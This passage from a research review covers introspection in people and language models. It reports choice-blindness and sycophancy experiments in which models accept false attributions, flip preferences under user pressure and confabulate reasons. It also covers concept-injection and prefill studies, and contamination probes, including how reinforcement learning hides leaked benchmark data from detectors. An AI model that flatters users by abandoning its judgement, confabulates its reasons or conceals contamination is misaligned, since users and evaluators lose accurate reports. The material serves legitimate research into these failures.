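| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| … without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Identified their method exactly (chance is about 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

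People knew which factors had mattered to them much better than they knew how they had combined those factors. Specialists were surprised by how well people knew what had mattered. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Their average prediction for the method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

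Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who said they had more insight into their own minds were no more accurate than others, so confidence in one's own introspection seems to be a poor guide to its accuracy.

### What an outsider could work out

A correlation of 0.80 doesn't prove that people looked inward, because they could have reached their answers in ways that an outsider could too. After 100 choices, a person might notice that they kept picking the bigger home and conclude that size mattered to them. They might also rely on a common theory, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed.

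Morris and colleagues therefore recruited outside observers and matched each one with a participant from the first homes study or the film study. The observer saw the same 100 pairs, learned which option the participant had chosen each time, and pressed the same button. Observers then answered the same questions about that participant's weights and method. Unlike the original participants, they earned a bonus for accuracy.

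The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. Those people were also more likely to identify their method exactly, though this difference was smaller and statistically weaker. They evidently knew something about their own choices that the observers could not learn by watching, which justifies talking about introspection. For homes, however, the observers achieved most of the same accuracy without it.

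This is a tougher comparison than the one in the job-application study, because these observers saw every choice. The control shows that people knew more than another person could infer from their choices. It doesn't show that no observer could have inferred as much, because the computer calculated the weights from those same choices.

Another kind of private knowledge might explain the advantage. Someone who lives in Manhattan may know that they accept small homes for the sake of location, and infer their weights from that. Morris and colleagues found no sign of this. Observers did no better when they resembled the other person in age, race and so on, and people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their choices. Morris and colleagues still consider the question open, and suggest changing how people choose in a way that nobody would predict, for instance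 with a subtle visual cue, and seeing whether people can report the change.

Testing whether someone knows how they reached an answer therefore requires an independent measure of the process to compare with their report. It also requires an observer who has seen the same behaviour, because a correct report may otherwise be a good guess. The arithmetic studies measure the process with timings and brain recordings, but they have no observer. Holding problem size constant partly makes up for this by removing the most obvious clue, but people may still notice that an answer came quickly and infer that they remembered it.

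### Why films were harder than homes

About half the people in the homes studies based their decisions on a single attribute, compared with 15% in the film study. These people only had to name that attribute to get a correlation close to 1. The results are still good without them, so they don't explain most of the accuracy, but many people's choices were simple, which made the task easier.

People do less well in some similar tasks. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, asked people to choose among imaginary high schools described by seven attributes and then say what percentage of their decisions had depended on each. Across four studies, the average correlation between the stated weights and those fitted to their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Some of the shortfall comes from the measurement. In the first study, the correlation was 0.52 for real participants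 and only 0.79 for simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Morris and colleagues, who compared the nine weights within each person. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one attribute at a time, testing in effect whether those who said they cared most about graduation rates really did. They also had only 14 choices from each person, while Morris and colleagues had 100. Even so, Cash and Oppenheimer's participants fell well short of what perfect self-knowledge would have produced on the same measure.

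The homes and films tasks made self-knowledge easier in other ways too. People were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Little was at stake, and there was nothing embarrassing to admit, as there might be in a choice between job applicants. Most importantly, the table showed every attribute and the questionnaire listed them all again, whereas the shoppers in the stocking study would have had to think of position for themselves. Morris and colleagues expect that people may be less aware of what influences them when nobody has listed the attributes for them, as in most everyday choices.

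## Does a model notice when it is credited with an answer it did not give?

A choice blindness experiment needs only an answer, a swap and a request for reasons, so researchers can run it on a language model with few changes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested both people and models on a task that AI companies pay people to do. A rater reads a message and two AI-written responses, then picks the better response. Developers train models on large numbers of these picks, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers use language models as raters instead.

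### Raters who defended the response they had rejected

Wu recruited 50 people online and had each of them choose one response from each of 20 pairs. After half of the choices, raters saw the chosen response alone on a new page and had to justify picking it. Four times per person, Wu showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that labeled it as the rater's choice. Raters objected to 18 of these 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

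Wu had language models sort the written reasons by what they referred to, and then checked the sorting by hand.

| What the rater wrote about | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response they had really chosen | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that were only in the chosen response |
| The response on the page | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps", when only the rejected response had one |
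| Neither in particular | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The 21% are the clear cases of confabulation. One rater had picked a response that explained Lucifer's title of "morning star" through the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

The 34.5% are harder to interpret. Wu treats them as a sign that people had detected the swap without being able to say so. But these people may have remembered why they chose the first response and not reread the page, so their reasons could be true accounts of the real choice. Nine people who had never objected also described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, as did some of the silent participants in the pupil study by Grassi and colleagues.

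Many raters probably had little preference to defend. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

Wu also examined how wrong labels affect training in two small models that learned to score responses from raters' picks. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong in one model and 32.6% in the other. Accuracy, the usual check, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were wrong. Nobody secretly swaps responses in ordinary rating work, so although the human experiment shows that raters would miss most errors of this kind, it doesn't show that most of their labels are wrong.

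### Fifteen models in the same position

Wu then gave 200 pairs of responses to fifteen models from eight companies. Each model chose one response from each pair and explained why. In the next message, the user credited it with the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that response stronger. In a control condition, the user sent the same message but named the response the model had chosen.

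Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 objected 99 times out of 100. In the one exception, which resembles the human cases, the model had preferred response B because B tried to steer the discussion towards practical steps. When the user credited the model with choosing A, it praised A for being direct and called B's contribution a confusing tangent.

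On these numbers, most of the models did far better than the people, but the models still had their earlier choice and reasons in front of them in the conversation, while a rater who had moved on to the next page had to remember the rejected response. A fair human comparison would be someone holding a signed note that says "I chose B, because it is more practical". If they objected to being told that they chose A, that would show only that they could read the note.

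To see how much the models relied on their written reasons, Wu repeated the test but had them give only the letter of their choice in the first turn. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, then accepted 51.7% of the false choices, up from 1.5%. The increase was statistically significant in only four of the fifteen models, although Wu's abstract presents a rise from near zero to over 50% as the general result. Six models still objected almost every time, and one accepted fewer false choices than before.

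Wu concludes that some models had been checking the user's claim against their own earlier text, while others judged the two responses again. This is plausible, but the letter each model had chosen was still visible, even to the models that failed. Those models may have taken the user's remark as a request to argue for the other side. The test would count that as blindness, even though the model would have noticed that the user had its choice wrong.

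Models were also more likely to accept the swap when their original preference was weak. Wu's measure of weakness is rough, though, because it counts a preference as weak if it went against the human label, and a model can strongly prefer an answer that the human raters rejected.

### Giving way is not blindness

In another condition, the user credited the model with its real choice but disagreed with it, saying that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. A median of 91.4% of choices flipped across thirteen models. (Wu left out the other two because a coding error had mixed the pressure with a false attribution.)

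These models changed their choice because someone objected to it, which researchers call sycophancy. There was no false record for them to detect. Models that almost never accepted a false attribution stated calmly did change their choice when someone openly disagreed, so changing a choice doesn't show that a model has lost track of what it chose. If an experiment combines a false attribution with pressure, its results can't show whether the model lost track of its choice or yielded to the pressure.

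Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that models also favour an answer when it is shown as their own. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. The model could then change its answer after reading invented advice attributed to another model. The researchers either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".

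The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice contradicted its answer, those rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Seeing the answer gave the model no new information about the city, yet its confidence rose. The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model. The model then changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a related effect. Models rated the same piece of work more favourably when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation, but not when they were merely told that they had written it.

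In one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. This shows that it wasn't just copying the answer attributed to it, but not that it noticed the swap, because it could have worked out the answer again and got a different result from the one displayed.

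### Is there any record besides the words?

Someone who secretly picks a card has a private record of the choice. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that we shouldn't assume the same of a model. Suppose a user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". After some further questions, the user asks for the number, and the model says 7.

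The game can be repeated many times, with the program always picking the most probable token until the final question and drawing at random only for the last reply. Every run is then identical up to that point, so the network is in the same state each time. Yet one run may end with 7 and another with 4. Neither number can have been chosen earlier, because the runs did not differ until the last draw. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of reading an earlier choice into a later report "deferred commitment". The same applies to reasons, since a model can build an explanation on an answer that is already written.

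Shkolnikov acknowledges that the argument has a limit, since the shared state may lean heavily towards 7 even if it doesn't contain a definite choice. Besides its words, a model also keeps some intermediate results for each token it processes, in a key-value cache that later passes can look up. If those results include what the model was about to say, they form a kind of private record, and researchers can test whether the model uses it.

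### Words put in a model's mouth

Such a test is possible with a prefill, which is text that someone else places at the start of a model's reply as though the model had written it. In Wu's experiment, the conversation contradicted the user's false claim, but a prefill puts the false answer in the conversation itself, so rereading would only confirm it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said it was an accident.

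A model could reach that verdict in two ways. It could reread the sentence and judge afresh that "bread" was an unlikely reply, or it could look up what it had been about to say. To find out which, Lindsey tampered with the earlier activity by a method called concept injection:

1. Ask the model to tell you about bread, and record its internal activations just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words, and subtract their average. What remains is a list of numbers, v, that stands for the concept of bread.
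3. While the model reads an unrelated sentence, replace its activations h at one layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection.

When Lindsey injected "bread" while Claude Opus 4.1 was reading the sentence, before the forced reply, it became more likely to say it had meant the word. It also made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. This is close to the card trick, except that the experimenter has altered both the choice and the record of it.

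Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the concept of a different word had less effect, so a disturbance alone doesn't explain the change. Injecting "bread" only after the forced reply didn't change the model's verdict. The verdict therefore depended on activity from before the reply, which supports the idea that the model looks up something like an earlier intention.

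Another possibility is that the injection makes the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looks like a sensible reply when the model judges it afresh. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, but this only partly addresses the possibility, because he also suggests that copying text and reporting "thoughts" use different parts of the network's activity. A model might copy a sentence perfectly even if the injection has changed what it takes the sentence to be about.

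### How well models detect an injection

Lindsey also told models that a researcher might inject a thought and asked them directly whether they detected one. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. A response counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

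Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, that they don't encounter this situation in ordinary use, and that the mechanisms could be shallow and narrow. Models also described how the injected thought felt, but the experiment can't confirm those descriptions. The prefill test worked best with injections a little over halfway through the network, while asking the model directly worked best with injections about two-thirds of the way through. This suggests separate mechanisms rather than one general ability to introspect.

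Other researchers have reproduced the basic result in models with publicly available weights. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave signs of detecting a concept that the researchers had injected only into the stored activity of an earlier turn. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) covers 821 concepts in Qwen and Llama models, which often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces noticing and naming to largely different parts of the network. It also reports that before Gemma 3 27B was trained to be an assistant, it couldn't tell injections from ordinary trials, and reported an injection on 42.3% of ordinary trials, about as often as when there was one.

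In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what the models are detecting. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these as injected thoughts, and they still couldn't distinguish the two kinds of trial when "manipulated text" was one of the options. The models may be responding to anything unusual, whether in the prompt or inside the network.

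This objection is weaker against the prefill experiment. An unrelated concept should seem as unusual as "bread", but it did less to make the model accept the word, so the content of the earlier activity mattered, not just its strangeness.

### What the model checks the words against

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for the stored intention itself. They first showed that the state of Llama 3.1 70B before it writes its first word usually favours one topic strongly, though the model hasn't necessarily made a definite choice in Shkolnikov's sense. Given an open request such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", it kept returning to the same few foods over 50 attempts. The choices of the version without assistant training varied much more.

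They then asked the model to answer a request and report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Before it reported, they overwrote what it had stored while reading the user's request. They did this in two directions:

- **Creating a false alarm.** The model freely chose a food and wrote about it. The researchers replaced the stored activity for "Think of a food" with activity from "Describe haggis". The model now reported that its own answer had been prefilled. This worked for all eight topics they tried, at one moment or another.
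- **Hiding a real prefill.** The researchers began the answer with "Haggis is", and the model correctly reported a prefill. After they put in the stored activity from "Describe haggis", it accepted the words as its own. Across five topics, the probability of reporting a prefill had been between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other four.

The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was finished, just before the model gave its verdict. So the model seems to make the comparison when it is asked, rather than while writing the answer.

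Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored activity as the model's intention. Their results fit that interpretation, but the replacement changed everything stored at those tokens, including the request. A stored request to describe haggis, followed by an essay on pizza, would be good evidence of tampering whether or not the model had ever formed a plan. The experiment therefore shows which tokens the model draws on more clearly than what information it uses from them. It also used a single model and very simple requests.

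Models react to their own text even when nobody asks about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured how widely models spread probability over possible next tokens. In five models, the spread was narrower when a model read its own writing than when it read any other model's. This reaction partly reflects how surprising the latest token is, but the part of the replaced activity that carried surprise did not affect the model's judgment about prefills. A model can therefore process words it did not write differently and still claim them as its own. Similarly, people's pupils widened at a swapped picture that they went on to defend.

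### How often models spot a prefill

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used only a model's inputs and outputs to measure whether it recognizes inserted text. They collected questions about everyday preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that the model answered the same way in seven different wordings. Then they inserted text arguing for one side into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether someone else had inserted any of its text.

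Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions that went against its preference, depending on where they were placed, and never flagged its own text. With the most explicit prompting, it caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. The lower rates therefore depended as much on how the researchers asked as on what the model could detect.

Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference. When they prefilled the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but continued in the same direction in 28% of trials. When they inserted an earlier turn, it returned to its own preference without flagging anything, also in 28% of trials. Across eight models, flagging and returning to the usual preference were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

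Whether a model went back to its preference depended mostly on whether the inserted text opposed that preference, while Claude models' ability to flag the text depended more on style. They caught more insertions when another model had reworded the text, and Opus 4.5 caught fewer when the text imitated its own writing. In one set of transcripts, Opus 4.5 picked up on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left behind. Some models were also more likely to claim a piece of programming work as their own if it had succeeded. A model that relies on style can recognise inserted text without a record of what it intended to say.

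When Wang and colleagues asked fourteen models to continue a conversation in which one of the model's turns had been replaced, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement unprompted. Similarly, a user who asks a model to explain an answer usually assumes the model gave that answer and doesn't ask whether it did.

### What a swap can measure

Suppose a model answers 160 to the problem about Jack's books, and the user replies, "Great, so you got 175. How?" The model can object because it rereads its answer, because it does the sum again, or because the stored activity favours 160. Any of these can happen whether it remembered the 160 from training or calculated it. A model that accepts the 175 and writes steps towards it shows that it can produce reasons for an answer it didn't reach. But it may still have calculated the 160, and then either failed to check or deferred to the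 user.

Swaps and prefills test whether a model keeps a record of its choice and uses it when asked for reasons. The best evidence for a private record comes from the experiments in which altering stored activity changed the verdict. But as far as anyone has shown, that record contains only a word or topic the model was going to produce. An intention to say "160" would look the same in this test whether it came from a remembered link or from calculating 12 × 80 ÷ 6.

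## Has the model seen the question before?

A model can retrieve an answer only if its training data contained the question in some form. A few research models, such as Pythia and OLMo, have published training data that anyone can search, but searching for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. Most developers don't publish their data, so researchers use tests called contamination probes, which look for signs in the model's behavior that the question was in its training data.

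### Finishing a question from its opening words

One probe checks whether a model can recite the rest of a question. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran it like this:

1. Cut a benchmark problem off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length.
2. Let the model continue the text, always taking the most probable token.
3. Check whether it reproduces the missing part word for word.
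4. Check whether the continuation also contains the right answer.

The probe needs only the model's output, provided that the model will continue raw text and not just reply to it as an assistant.

One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, asks how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the question exactly, then a chain of reasoning and the right answer, 7. The table gives results for a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

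| Benchmark | Completed exactly from the first 60% | Right answer from the first 60% | Right answer from the full question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

The last two sets are newer than the model, and it can't complete their questions. That is strong evidence that it had seen many of the older problems. On AIME 2024, it got four of the 30 problems right whether it was given the whole question or only the first 40%.

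The comparison with Llama3.1-8B is weaker evidence. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the model completed 3.8% of the questions and correctly answered 2.4%. But it correctly answered only 1.6% of the full questions, so truncating them could barely lower its score. The version of Llama trained as an assistant correctly answered 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of the truncated ones.

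A right answer to half a question doesn't prove that the model remembered the answer. It may have recited the rest of the question and then solved the problem in the ordinary way. The probe is therefore more direct evidence that the model remembers the question than that it remembers the answer.

A low completion rate doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the questions. Qwen3-14B scored 74% on the full MATH-500 questions both before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, but the share of questions it completed exactly from their first 60% fell from 43.6% to 7.4%. The later training may have changed how the model responds to a fragment without removing what it memorized.

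### When random rewards seemed to teach mathematics

Contamination can also mislead researchers about how models learn. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, a model attempts each problem, a program rewards correct answers, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Several studies found that Qwen models improved even when the rewards were random or wrong.

Wu and colleagues reproduced this by rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random half the time, or for matching a common wrong answer. Its MATH-500 score rose noticeably in both cases, while Llama's barely moved or fell. Before this training, the Qwen model scored 50.6% with its official chat format and 72.2% without it, and much of the apparent learning only made up that difference.

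The researchers then tried problems that the model could not have seen. They used a program to generate arithmetic expressions from random whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes, and trained the model on expressions with five or ten steps. Correct rewards now produced steady improvement, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse.

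Their explanation depends on a limit that the training method places on each update. Once a token's probability has moved about 20% from its old value, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards raise and lower the probability by roughly equal amounts. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so random rewards tend to raise the probability overall. Random rewards therefore reinforce what the model was already confident about, which on MATH-500 would include remembered answers.

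The explanation would apply equally well to answers the model was confident about because it could work them out. Besides being new, the random arithmetic problems differed from MATH-500 in having long decimal answers. The model almost never got one exactly right, so the researchers had to give partial credit for near misses. Contamination is a good explanation for the difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

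### Text that surprises the model too little

Training raises the probability that a model gives to the text it is trained on. A likelihood probe therefore measures how well the model predicts the exact wording of a question. For a text x of T tokens, the usual measure is the average loss:

L(x) = −(1/T) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)]

A low loss means that the model gave most of the words a high probability. To calculate the loss, the tester needs the probability of every token in the text. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a downloadable model, but many commercial services don't reveal them.

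Simple or formulaic text also has a low loss, even if the model has never seen it. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes two common refinements. Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, since a text from the training data should contain few tokens that the model finds very improbable. The zlib ratio adjusts the loss for how much an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text, which is a rough measure of how predictable the text is in itself.

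A single question gives a noisy result, so a method called dataset inference pools many questions and tests whether the model shows more signs of having trained on them than on a comparison set. The comparison questions must be of the same kind and known to be absent from the training data. Otherwise, a difference in style or difficulty can look like exposure. Suitable comparison questions are hard to find for a well-known benchmark.

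### Adding related examples

Zawalski and colleagues proposed a probe that needs no comparison set, called Contamination Detection via Context, or CoDeC. If a dataset is new to a model, seeing one example from it should help the model predict the next. If the model already knows the dataset, an extra example teaches it nothing and may disrupt its memory of the wording. The procedure has four steps:

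1. Measure the model's average log-probability for the tokens of a text x.
2. Put another text from the same dataset in front of x and measure x again.
3. Subtract the first result from the second to get Δ(x).
4. Repeat for the whole dataset. The score is the share of texts for which Δ(x) is negative.

Like the likelihood probes, this method requires token probabilities. In one example, Pythia 1.4B assigned higher probabilities to most words in a school problem about the number of boys and girls in a class when it followed a problem about tickets to a ball game from the same unseen benchmark. With two physics abstracts from its training data, the model assigned lower probabilities to nearly every word of the second when it followed the first.

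Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 models with known training data. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to something the model has seen than to something it hasn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Across whole datasets, CoDeC reached 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the zlib ratio, 78.5% for Min-K% and 75.7% for plain loss. They treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning and one below 60% as generally no evidence of contamination.

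The probe detects familiarity with a kind of text, not with a particular question. When the researchers trained a model on part of a benchmark, the score also rose very high for questions from that benchmark that the model had not seen. This helps the probe detect reworded questions, because training on altered copies raises the score too. But a high score doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data, and formatting changes can lower the score even when it was. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, scored above 99% on everything because its predictions kept ending the text and starting a chat.

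In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) gave such methods a harder test, using sets the size of a typical benchmark, some from Pythia's training data and some from closely matched text held out of it. CoDeC flagged all 32 cases, half of them wrongly. Dataset inference got 28 right, but only because it had a properly matched comparison set. A version that generates its own comparison text got 12 right. Across all experiments, the three methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that a developer's disclosure of its training data is still the most reliable evidence.

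### How later training hides the traces

Models trained to reason at length are even harder to test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, contaminated some on purpose. They took six benchmarks and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of the questions, with solutions written by a stronger model, along with ordinary training material. Its average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a model that had only the ordinary material. Next they gave the contaminated model a short course of reinforcement learning on other questions, and checked how well ten detectors could tell the contaminated half from the untouched half. These are the AUCs for four of the better ones:

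| Detector | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA, which uses a reference model | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| Loss | 75.5% | 61.3% |
| Min-K% | 75.0% | 61.3% |
| Max-K%, which uses the most probable tokens | 69.8% | 52.4% |

With more reinforcement learning, the last three approached chance. The model still benefited from the leaked questions, scoring 45.6%, about five points more than an uncontaminated model given the same reinforcement learning. The researchers traced the drop in detection to the limit on updates, which is also part of the explanation of random rewards. When they removed the limit, the loss detector's AUC fell by only 2.2 points instead of 14.2.

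Leaked questions were hardest to detect when the researchers added them at the end, to models that could already reason at length. One such model, a Llama trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, improved from 48.4% to 60.1%. Across four models, LiRA's average AUC was between 52% and 66%, and a completion probe from Wu and colleagues scored 50% to 57%. The models' confidence had risen about as much on the untouched questions as on the leaked ones.

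Wang and colleagues suggest that these models learned a way of reasoning that carried over to similar questions, rather than just memorising particular solutions. If so, part of the increase in score came from better reasoning, even though the researchers had trained the models on the test.

Someone who wants to hide contamination can also reword the questions or their solutions. This defeats any probe that looks for exact wording, but Lan and colleagues found that the model can still have an advantage on the originals. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination.

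### From exposure to recall

Even if a probe proved that the problem about Jack's books was in a model's training data, that wouldn't show that the model recalled its answer. Having seen the problem makes recall possible, but the model could still have worked out the answer, just as a student may work through an exam question they have seen before.

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) used CoDeC to check the benchmarks on which they tested their own reasoning method. Qwen3-4B had a CoDeC score of 45.9% on MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500, while the older Pythia-1.4B had a score of 14.9%. They inferred that much of the test set could be solved by recall. The gap between the models suggests exposure, but 45.9% is below the level at which Zawalski and colleagues see evidence of contamination. Neither score measures how many answers the model remembered.

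*Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a small study of programming problems, looked for signs of recall by giving a model the same problem in several separate sessions. On one problem, suspected of contamination because of earlier reports about Claude Opus 4.5, the model in the study wrote out its reasoning, took 16.8 seconds on average and produced five different versions of the solution, which one would not expect if it were reciting a stored one. On problems that the study did classify as contaminated, the model answered without written reasoning and took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 18.5 for the others. Response time and missing reasoning are weaker evidence than how much the solutions vary, because a model that worked out the answer internally could also respond quickly without writing out its reasoning.

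A test that finds no sign that the model has seen the question also doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to the answer. The model may have seen the question in another wording or language, or later training may have hidden the traces. Even if it never saw the question, it could have guessed.

### Questions with no answer to remember

The strongest control is a question whose answer didn't exist when the model was trained, because researchers then don't have to establish what was in the training data. They can generate such questions at random, as Wu and colleagues did with arithmetic, take them from new contests, or keep a test private. Private tests don't stay new for long after publication. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reuses questions about company reports that their creator had kept off the public web until release. It still compares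 models with different training cut-offs, in case some were trained on the questions after their release.

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a stronger test, because nobody has the answer. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of reducing a square grid of numbers to a single number. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, the change of sign makes a big difference for larger grids. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant of an n-by-n grid grows only as a polynomial in n. The conjecture was that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's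 proof gives a minimum of exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations, which eventually exceeds any polynomial.

A model asked whether VP and VNP differ could have retrieved "probably yes" from decades of papers about the conjecture, but no proof existed for it to retrieve. So the control works for the proof and the new bound, but not for the yes-or-no answer.

The models may well have recalled methods. Aaronson notes that both proofs end with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Human mathematicians also rely on known methods, and Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, suspects that 99% of all theorems use mathematics that already existed. Applying a known method to a new problem still counts as reasoning, as does applying a solution template to an altered twin.

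It can be hard to establish that a problem is new. In October 2025, there were reports that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found the solutions in published papers. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe their own work with the model on these problems in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). An online index then listed 685 of 1,105 Erdős problems as open, which means only that its editors didn't know of a solution. Because the problems are scattered across many sources, mathematicians had already wasted effort on some that others had solved.

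When a model finds a paper by searching, its answer comes from a document it has just read rather than from recall of its training or reasoning about the question. A record of the model's searches would reveal this, but a test for contamination might not.

Sometimes people find an earlier solution only after the model has written a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős Problem 397 in January 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the problem turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. The model may have remembered a solution to the test question or found the proof independently. An AI system solved Problem 728 the same month, and a volunteer with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked for one but found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) points out that nobody can prove that none exists.

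*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives an idea of how often this happens, using a public register of AI work on Erdős problems up to June 2026. The register lists about 85 results that AI produced with little human help when no comparable work was known. People later found comparable work for about 25 of them. The risk is much smaller for a famous problem like VP ≠ VNP, which specialists had followed for over four decades.

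Success on a new question shows that a model can reason, but not that it reasoned when it answered an old one. A model that can prove VP ≠ VNP might still give Jack's page count from memory. To find out whether it did, researchers have to experiment on the old question itself, for instance with the Zero-CoT Probe, which stops the model from writing any steps.

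## Does the answer survive when the reasoning is cut or the question is changed?

When a researcher cuts a model's written steps, the model could still get its answer from recall or latent computation. Changing the numbers in the question as well rules out recall. The table shows how a model could reach the right answer with neither change, either one, or both, using the problem about Jack's 6 books and an altered version with 5 books in a 15-inch stack.

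| | Steps allowed | Steps cut |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 160, by recall, latent computation or written steps | 160, by recall or latent computation |
| Altered twin | 270, by latent computation or written steps | 270, by latent computation only |

A model should do better on the original question than on the changed version only if it has memorized the original answer and must respond without writing out its reasoning.

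Lan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math, a small model specialised in mathematics, in all four conditions. The questions came from the part of its training data taken from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems. When the model could write out its steps, it solved 94.6% of the reworded questions, which kept the original numbers, and 96.2% of their twins. When it had to answer at once, it solved 42.3% of the reworded questions and 33.2% of the twins, so its memory of the answers made a difference only when it couldn't write out its steps.

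An answer that stays the same when the reasoning is cut wasn't necessarily recalled. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a model that forecasts events. On 67% of the questions, the model gave the same answer with its reasoning section left empty as it usually gave after reasoning. Assuming the events happened after its training, it can't have remembered how they turned out.

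### The Zero-CoT Probe

Lan and colleagues turned the comparison into a test for contamination, the Zero-CoT Probe ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). It works as follows:

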